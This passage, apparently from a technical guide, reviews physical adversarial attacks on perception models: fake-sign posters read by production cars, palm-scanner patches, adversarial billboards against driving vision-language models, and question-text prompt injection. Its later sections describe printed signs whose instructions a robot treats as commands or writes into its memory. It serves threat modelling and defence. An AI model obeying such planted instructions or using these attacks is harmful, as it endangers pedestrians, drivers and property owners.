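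The two protections cover different attacks. Radar can confirm that something is in the road, but it can't read a speed limit, so a vote between sensors does little against a false sign on an empty road. The map is more relevant there, at least where enough cars have passed since the sign went up. Mobileye has an obvious interest in its answer, and Ismail reports no test of it. Still, the reply shows that a threat model for a whole car has to go beyond the recognition model and state which other sensors and records the attacker has to get past.

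*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier research on attacks that caused a detector to miss more than 70% of its targets. These attacks could still have no effect on the driving system as a whole when the tests included the software that tracks objects, plans a route and controls the car.

### A poster that two cars read as a sign

An attacker should do better by making fake signs appear, since memory makes these attacks more effective. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack, DiffSign, on two production cars. DiffSign uses an image generator to design a picture that looks like graffiti or a logo to people but is recognised as a particular sign by a sign reader. The attacker prints the picture as a 60 cm × 60 cm poster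 and doesn't need to touch a real sign.

The attacker has full knowledge of the surrogate, YOLO v5, and none of the car's own model. To build a speed-limit attack, the researchers first trained YOLO v5 on TT100K, a public collection of traffic-sign pictures, so the attacker needs similar data but not the carmaker's. They chose YOLO v5 partly because earlier papers had used it successfully against commercial cars. An attacker can therefore learn from published work which surrogates tend to produce attacks that transfer, even under a threat model that assumes no knowledge of the target.

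They first filmed the posters outdoors from several angles and up to 30 metres away, then ran YOLO v5 on the videos. The table gives the share of frames in which the model detected the intended sign.

| Fake sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

Ma and colleagues argue that, for a car with memory, a 47.8% attack success rate at night can amount to 100% at the system level.

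The tests of DiffSign on cars used the 5 km/h sign and a "children crossing" sign, since one of the cars does not recognise stop signs. The researchers drove past each poster ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side. An experimenter in the back watched the dashboard and the central screen, and a pass counted as a success if the false sign appeared there. Between passes, they moved the car away from the site and made sure the sign was no longer in its memory, so that one success could not carry over into the next pass. DiffSign succeeded in 97% of the passes.

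| | Wang, Xie and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hide a real sign | Make a false sign appear |
| Production cars | Four | Two |
| Signs | Stop, 25 mph | 5 km/h, children crossing |
| Surrogates | YOLO v5, Faster R-CNN | YOLO v5 |
| Repetitions | Three per combination | Ten per scenario |
| Success on the cars | 6.67% | 97% |

The two results are compatible, and they differ in the direction expected from memory. But the difference can't all be attributed to memory, because the studies also used different attacks, signs and cars, and DiffSign transfers better than older methods. In simulations, a fake stop sign made with SIB fooled its surrogate 98.6% of the time and seven other detectors between 0.5% and 20.4% of the time. DiffSign fooled its surrogate 82.2% of the time and the seven others between 42% and 100%. Separating the two explanations would require showing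 the older fake signs to the same cars, or using the image generator to hide signs.

It would also be useful to compare DiffSign with an ordinary counterfeit sign. Anyone can print a standard 5 km/h sign and put it up by the road, and a car ought to read it. DiffSign's claimed advantage is that people will not notice or object to the poster, so the evidence about people matters as much as the evidence about cars. When Ma and colleagues asked 121 participants, only 21% thought DiffSign's pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine ones. But only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life. People seem unlikely to mistake the posters for real signs, but they may still find them out of place.

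### A sign on the dashboard and a car that brakes

A false sign on the dashboard is a system-level success against sign recognition, but it does not show that the car would brake, since a driver may ignore the display and an automated system may have other information. To study the car's response, Ma and colleagues used a fake stop sign in a simulator. The simulated car stopped in all ten trials with DiffSign and in none with three alternatives (SIB and two versions of an older image-generator attack).

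Distance explains most of this difference. In a separate comparison on real video, a detector recognised the SIB sign from up to about 15 metres away and the DiffSign poster from up to 30 metres, even though SIB had been built on that detector. A fake sign needs only one detection to enter the car's memory, but that detection has to come early enough for the car to act on it. The formula for fake signs would count a single detection two metres before the sign as a success, even though it would not change how the car drives.

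*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) also measures success by what a simulated vehicle does. The attacker places a patch on the road, and the attack succeeds if the vehicle stops and so doesn't complete its route. The patches stopped vehicles run by several driving programs. Against one of these programs, TCP, the attack failed when the researchers didn't account for the simulator's lighting in the patch's design. A simulator can therefore show whether a wrong detection affects the rest of the driving software, though its lighting only approximates the lighting on a real road.

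Other recent work uses real signs with research models. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested four classifiers on photographs of a real 35 mph sign, taken from four distances. Two paper bars made with RP2 covered about 19% of the sign's surface. The ordinary versions of the classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained with the paper's defence did so in 12 of 16. The longest distance was 4.58 metres, and a moving car would normally have read the sign before getting that close. The attacker prepared the bars on other models and did not adapt them to the defence.

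*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tests more realistic distances, from 5 to 20 metres. The attacker places a small infrared display in front of a sign, and classifiers then often classify a stop sign as "no vehicles". The attack requires the car's camera to register infrared light, which depends on the product, so an attacker could not learn whether it would work on a particular car from knowledge of the model alone.

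An experiment's name can make it sound closer to a test of a finished product than it is. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) defines driving scenarios such as "Brake" and "Ignore stop". In its experiments with sign classifiers, "Brake" means that the classifier reads a speed-limit sign as the lowest limit. Whether a car would then brake depends on its memory, its map and its other sensors.

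A threat model can raise the same expectation by naming a manufacturer. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attacker who puts a fixed pattern on their own vehicle. As the viewing angle changes, the pattern is meant to make the car behind detect a cut-in and brake. The attacker either has full knowledge of the victim's perception model or transfers the pattern from a surrogate model to an "unknown target stack", meaning the whole chain of driving software. The threat model gives Tesla as an example. This identifies the kind of car the attacker has in mind, but only a test on such a car could support a claim about how it would respond.

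## Checking a published threat model for hidden assumptions

The attacker in a paper's experiments often differs from the one in its threat model. The threat model is usually described in a few paragraphs near the beginning, while details of the attacker's actual capabilities and knowledge are scattered through the experimental setup and the appendix. A reader can find most of the differences by asking six questions.

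1. What does the attacker alter, and where? Look for any step that changes pixels after the camera has recorded them.
2. Which data does the attacker read, and which do they write? A ban on changing the training data doesn't stop an attacker from reading it.
3. What does the attacker know beforehand? This includes the defence and the input the model will receive, as well as the model.
4. How many queries does the attacker make, to which system, and what comes back?
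5. Who has to cooperate, or at least not object?
6. Did the experiment obey the stated limits?

Three recent papers show how to use the list. *CAAP* is the study of printed patches on palms. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) puts adversarial pictures on simulated roadside advertising. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) presents a platform for testing models that answer questions about physical scenes.

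| Question | *CAAP* | Fernandez and colleagues | Lou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is altered? | The palm, with a printed patch | A bus shelter or billboard, in a simulator | Image files or the text of the question |
| Which data? | Reads the training images, changes nothing | None of the target's | None of the target's |
| What is known? | The whole recogniser | Three candidate models, but not which one the car uses | Similar public models, the exact image and the question |
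| Queries to the target? | Unlimited, since the attacker has the model | None in the transfer tests | None before the single attempt |
| Who must cooperate? | Nobody may object to the patch | Someone with access to the advertising space, unless the attacker breaks in | For the strongest attack, someone who controls the text prompt |
| Limits obeyed? | Partly | Yes for transfer, no for the "universal" picture | Yes, but no attack passed through a camera |

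### CAAP: a printed patch with full knowledge of the model

In the palmprint threat model, the attacker cannot change the recogniser, its training data or the scanner. But according to the same threat model, the researchers designed the patch using the training images, so the restriction on data stops the attacker from changing the images but not from reading them.

In digital tests, a single reusable patch made seven recognisers misidentify the person in 91.6% to 98.5% of images on average, depending on the collection. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. On the researchers' own collection, it worked 84% to 100% of the time against three models built for palmprints, but less than 9% of the time against four general image classifiers. All the impersonation tests used the same target identity, so they do not show whether some people are easier to impersonate than others.

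The digital patch also had an advantage over a printed one, because a small network chose its position, rotation, size, brightness and contrast for each test image. Someone with a paper patch can move and turn it, but cannot resize it for each scan. When the researchers removed this network and kept everything else, success against the three palmprint models fell from more than 99% to 62%, 57% and 36%. They did not test a patch that adapted during design and then stayed fixed, so it is still unknown how much printing would lower the success rate.

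The physical test involved ten people, whose patched hands the researchers photographed with a phone. They took 20 photographs of each person for each goal and counted the person as a success if any one of the 20 fooled the model. This is a generous measure. If each photograph had only a 10% chance of working, independently of the others, the person would count as a success with probability

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%$$

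The same attacker would succeed only 27% of the time against a scanner that allowed three attempts. The recognisers also matched every image to someone. A real scanner might reject a patched palm as a poor match or fail it in a liveness check, which the threat model leaves out.

These assumptions suit a worst-case test of the recogniser. They also suit the paper's test of a defence, in which the researchers retrained three models on patched palms and then designed new patches against the retrained models. The new patches succeeded less often, but often enough that retraining was only a partial defence. Readers cannot use the results to estimate how often a stranger could get past a commercial palm scanner.

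### The driving study: an attacker who doesn't know the car's model

Fernandez and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a car to accelerate towards a pedestrian or turn into a barrier. The car uses a vision-language model, which takes camera images and answers in text that includes a recommended action. The attacker can submit images to such models and read the answers, but does not know which model a particular car runs. The researchers designed a picture for each of three open-source models and tested each picture on the other two models. The table gives the success rates at a simulated pedestrian crossing.

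| Picture designed on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The abstract reports transfer rates of 73% to 91%, which a reader could easily mistake for success rates. They are ratios:

$$T_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}}{s_{ii}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the success rate on model $j$ of a picture designed on model $i$. In the crossing and motorway tests together, transferred pictures succeeded 58% to 74% of the time.

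The paper also reports a wrong ratio for pictures designed on LeapVAD and tested on OmniDrive. The formula gives 72.1/71.7, or 1.01, but the paper reports 0.85, which comes from dividing by OmniDrive's own 84.4% instead. The motorway results contain the same error. With the correction, OmniDrive goes from the least to the most vulnerable of the three models, with an average incoming ratio of 0.89 at the crossing, compared with 0.82 for Dolphins and 0.81 for LeapVAD. This undermines the paper's conclusion that OmniDrive's different image encoder partly protects it.

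Fernandez and colleagues planned to measure how often each model recommends an unsafe action when no adversarial picture is present, but they give no figure. Without that baseline, a reader cannot tell how many of the unsafe recommendations the pictures caused. Each success rate comes from five drives with 8 to 12 frames each, and neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene.

The transfer tests meet the most important limit, since the attacker never queries the target while designing the picture. They support the claim that pictures designed on one of these models often work on another in simulation. They provide little evidence about cars on the road, because an attack counted as successful when the model recommended the unsafe action, even if no car carried it out.

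### RedPhys: one attempt, prepared offline

Lou and colleagues set the strictest query limit of the three papers. The attacker prepares each case offline using other models, then submits it only once. The researchers tested 13 vision-language models by applying 12 attacks to 832 questions about driving, robot arms and other physical scenes.

The threat model limits the attacker's queries but partly offsets that limit by giving the attacker extra knowledge. Most of the visual attacks start from the exact image the model will receive, and the platform picks a wrong answer from the question's options as the target. Someone who wants to mislead a delivery robot does not know which frame the robot's model will analyse or what question it will be given about that frame.

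The reported success rates count every wrong answer, including those the models would have given anyway. With no attack, the models were wrong 32.9% of the time. If $e$ is this error rate and $a$ is the error rate under attack, the attack must have spoiled at least

$$r=\frac{a-e}{1-e}$$

of the answers that would have been right. The true share is higher if the attack also corrected some wrong answers.

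| Attack | What the attacker controls | Wrong answers | Right answers spoiled, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 32.9% | None |
| PhysPatch | Faint changes to part of the image | 33.0% | 0.1% |
| ImageMix | The whole image, blended with another | 44.8% | 18% |
| FigStep | An extra image containing misleading text | 49.4% | 25% |
| Chain-of-Attack | Faint changes to the whole image | 54.6% | 32% |
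| PromptInject | The text of the question | 64.8% | 48% |

The design is good for comparing models because every model is tested on the same prepared files. For example, PromptInject caused wrong answers 63.7% of the time in a small Qwen3.5 model and 64.3% of the time in one about 13 times as large, so size alone offered no protection. The results are only a lower bound on the success rate of an attacker who can try again after a failure. They also do not show what would happen to a real robot, and Lou and colleagues call for tests with printed and photographed attacks.

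### Common faults and where to find them

A threat model described as "black-box" may still allow thousands of queries. Fernandez and colleagues report about 6,000 per picture, from 150 rounds that each tested 20 random directions in two versions. They also scored every version on five slightly altered copies, so the total was 30,000 if each copy needed its own query. That many queries is practical in this study because the attacker can run them on local copies of open-source models, but it would be an obstacle if the same method had to run against a car. Abstracts seldom give this total, so a reader may have to calculate it from the methods section by multiplying the number of rounds, versions per round and copies per version.

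A surrogate may share training data or weights with the target. *CAAP* reports that patches designed on six recognisers fooled a seventh 79% to 99% of the time. The attacker does not have the seventh model, but all seven apparently learned from the same collection of palm images. In another test, patches designed on one collection and used on a second fooled one recogniser, CCNet, 28% of the time, compared with 79% for a patch designed on the second collection. Some other recognisers were just as vulnerable to both. Phrases such as "fine-tuned from" or "the same training split" are signs of shared weights or data. Shared starting weights probably inflated some of the FACESEC results too.

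The models used to design an attack can also be exactly the ones used to test it. The driving study's "universal" picture succeeded 64% to 70% of the time, but the researchers had designed it on all three of the models they then tested. The result shows that one picture can work on several known models, but not that it would work on an unknown one.

A paper's claims about physical attacks may rest entirely on simulation. A typical sign is the phrase "physically realizable" or "printable" in a paper that never mentions a printer or a camera. Fernandez and colleagues argue that their pictures are printable because they kept every colour value between 0 and 255. Any ordinary image file meets that condition, including one with colours that a printer can't reproduce.

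Simulated results can depend heavily on the settings. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz rebuilt the white-box version of GRAPHITE, the sticker attack on traffic signs. The published patches survived 77.5% of the simulated changes in viewpoint and lighting, and the rebuilt ones survived 75.4%. When the researchers tested against a different set of changes, the figure fell to 55.0%.

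They then printed patches on office paper and stuck them to a real stop sign in a laboratory. A slight change in camera angle could decide whether the attack worked, and they never consistently produced reliable patches. Their difficulties show that someone with the paper and the code may still need considerable time and skill, which a threat model should include among the attack's requirements. They do not prove that the attack fails, since Feng and colleagues had fooled a classifier with printed stickers outdoors.

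Papers also compare success rates across different threat models. In the RedPhys results, PromptInject looks far more dangerous than PhysPatch, but its attacker can rewrite the question put to the model. PhysPatch represents a printed patch, yet its changes had to be faint as well as confined to part of the image, whereas a real sticker can use any colour the printer offers. The 33.0% result therefore shows that faint local changes had no effect, but not whether a bold sticker would work. A fair ranking has to compare attackers with the same access, or at least include a column like the second one in the table above.

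### When the target reads text in the scene

A robot that runs on a vision-language model may read labels, screens and notices as it works. An attacker can then write a sentence with a marker pen instead of optimising a pattern, and needs no surrogate model. Limits on digital access, stored data and model knowledge do little to stop this attack.

A printed instruction changes no digital values, so it counts as input manipulation only under the strict reading, which bars any change to the scene. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* distinguishes this attack from an adversarial patch by what fails first. A patch makes the model misperceive the scene, whereas with a printed instruction the camera and text recognition work correctly, and the error is treating the text as a command.

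Patches and malicious signs need different defences. Better perception helps against a patch, but may only help a robot read a malicious sign more accurately. Filtering out malicious text is not enough either, because "Turn left" is harmless on most signs and dangerous only if it overrides what the robot's user asked for. The survey recommends tracking where each piece of information came from and what it is allowed to influence. This is harder for a car than for a warehouse robot, since a car has to obey some printed instructions from strangers, such as road signs. A threat model should therefore specify which text the system is meant to obey, and for which actions.

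Text can also get around a restriction on data access. If a robot saves what it reads in long-term memory, a passer-by with a sign can write to that memory without opening any file, and the instruction on the sign may affect tasks after the sign is gone. Only two of the survey's 58 attack records involve memory or similar stored context, so there is little evidence about how well such attacks work.

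As *Physical AI* points out, a robot's actions also change what it observes next. An attacker can't fully predict the viewing angle, but the robot might move closer to a sign to read it. Lou and colleagues found a related effect in software agents that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. One such agent was up to 8 percentage points more vulnerable to certain visual attacks than the same model without these tools, because zooming in gave it another look at the altered content.

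Success also needs a more careful definition. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* calls for separate rates for how often an attack changes the robot's plan and how often it produces the result the attacker wants. A robot may accept a malicious instruction and still fail to carry it out because the object is out of reach or a collision check stops the arm. The driving study measured only the recommendation, which is closer to the first rate.

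### A filled-in example for a door reader

The camera-controlled door does not read text, so its threat model can be short. *StyleAT* is a useful pattern, although it covers only digital attacks. It fixes how often the system may wrongly accept a match and states separately whether the attacker knows the model and whether they know the defence.

Its example false-match rate of 1 in 100 would be too high for a door that opens for any enrolled person. With 200 enrolled employees and independent comparisons, an ordinary stranger would match at least one of them about 87% of the time. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that would fall to about 0.2%.

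The example below uses an invented company, and the reader and its settings are also invented. A real owner would have to check each entry, especially the limit on attempts and the liveness test.

| Entry | Threat model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System | A face reader at an unattended side door opens for any of 200 employees. Its false-match rate is 1 in 100,000 per comparison. | Each extra employee gives a stranger another chance of a match. |
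| Goal | A stranger wants to open the door. Putting the reader out of action is excluded. | Dodging recognition gains a stranger nothing here, and employees have keys if the reader fails. |
| Scene | The attacker may wear or carry anything, including patches, masks, prints, screens and lamps. | Nobody watches the door. |
| Device | The attacker may stick things to the protective glass, but cannot reach the lens, interfere with the electronics or alter any value between sensor and lock. | Anyone can touch the glass, while the camera is sealed behind it and its shielded cable runs inside the wall. |
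| Data | The attacker has photographs of every employee, but has never been able to read or change the training set or the enrolment records. | The company's website shows its staff, and the reader does not update records automatically. |
| Knowledge | The attacker knows how the defences work and has the public model that the vendor retrained, but not the final weights. | The vendor's brochure names the public model, and details of a defence can leak. |
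| Queries at the door | The attacker has three attempts and sees only whether the door opens. The reader then stays locked until staff reset it. | A lock that reset itself every 15 minutes would allow 120 attempts in a ten-hour night. |
| Queries elsewhere | The attacker can make unlimited attempts on an identical unit, which gives no scores. They cannot extract its weights. | The vendor sells the unit to anyone. If a tester extracts the weights, the attacker becomes white-box. |
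| People | No employee or supplier helps the attacker. | Staff photograph each new employee with a bare face. Corrupt insiders need a separate threat model. |
| Test | An attack succeeds if the installed door opens within three attempts, with the liveness test switched on. Testers also try plain versions of each object. | Tests on image files would leave out the camera and the liveness test, and plain objects show how much the adversarial design adds. |
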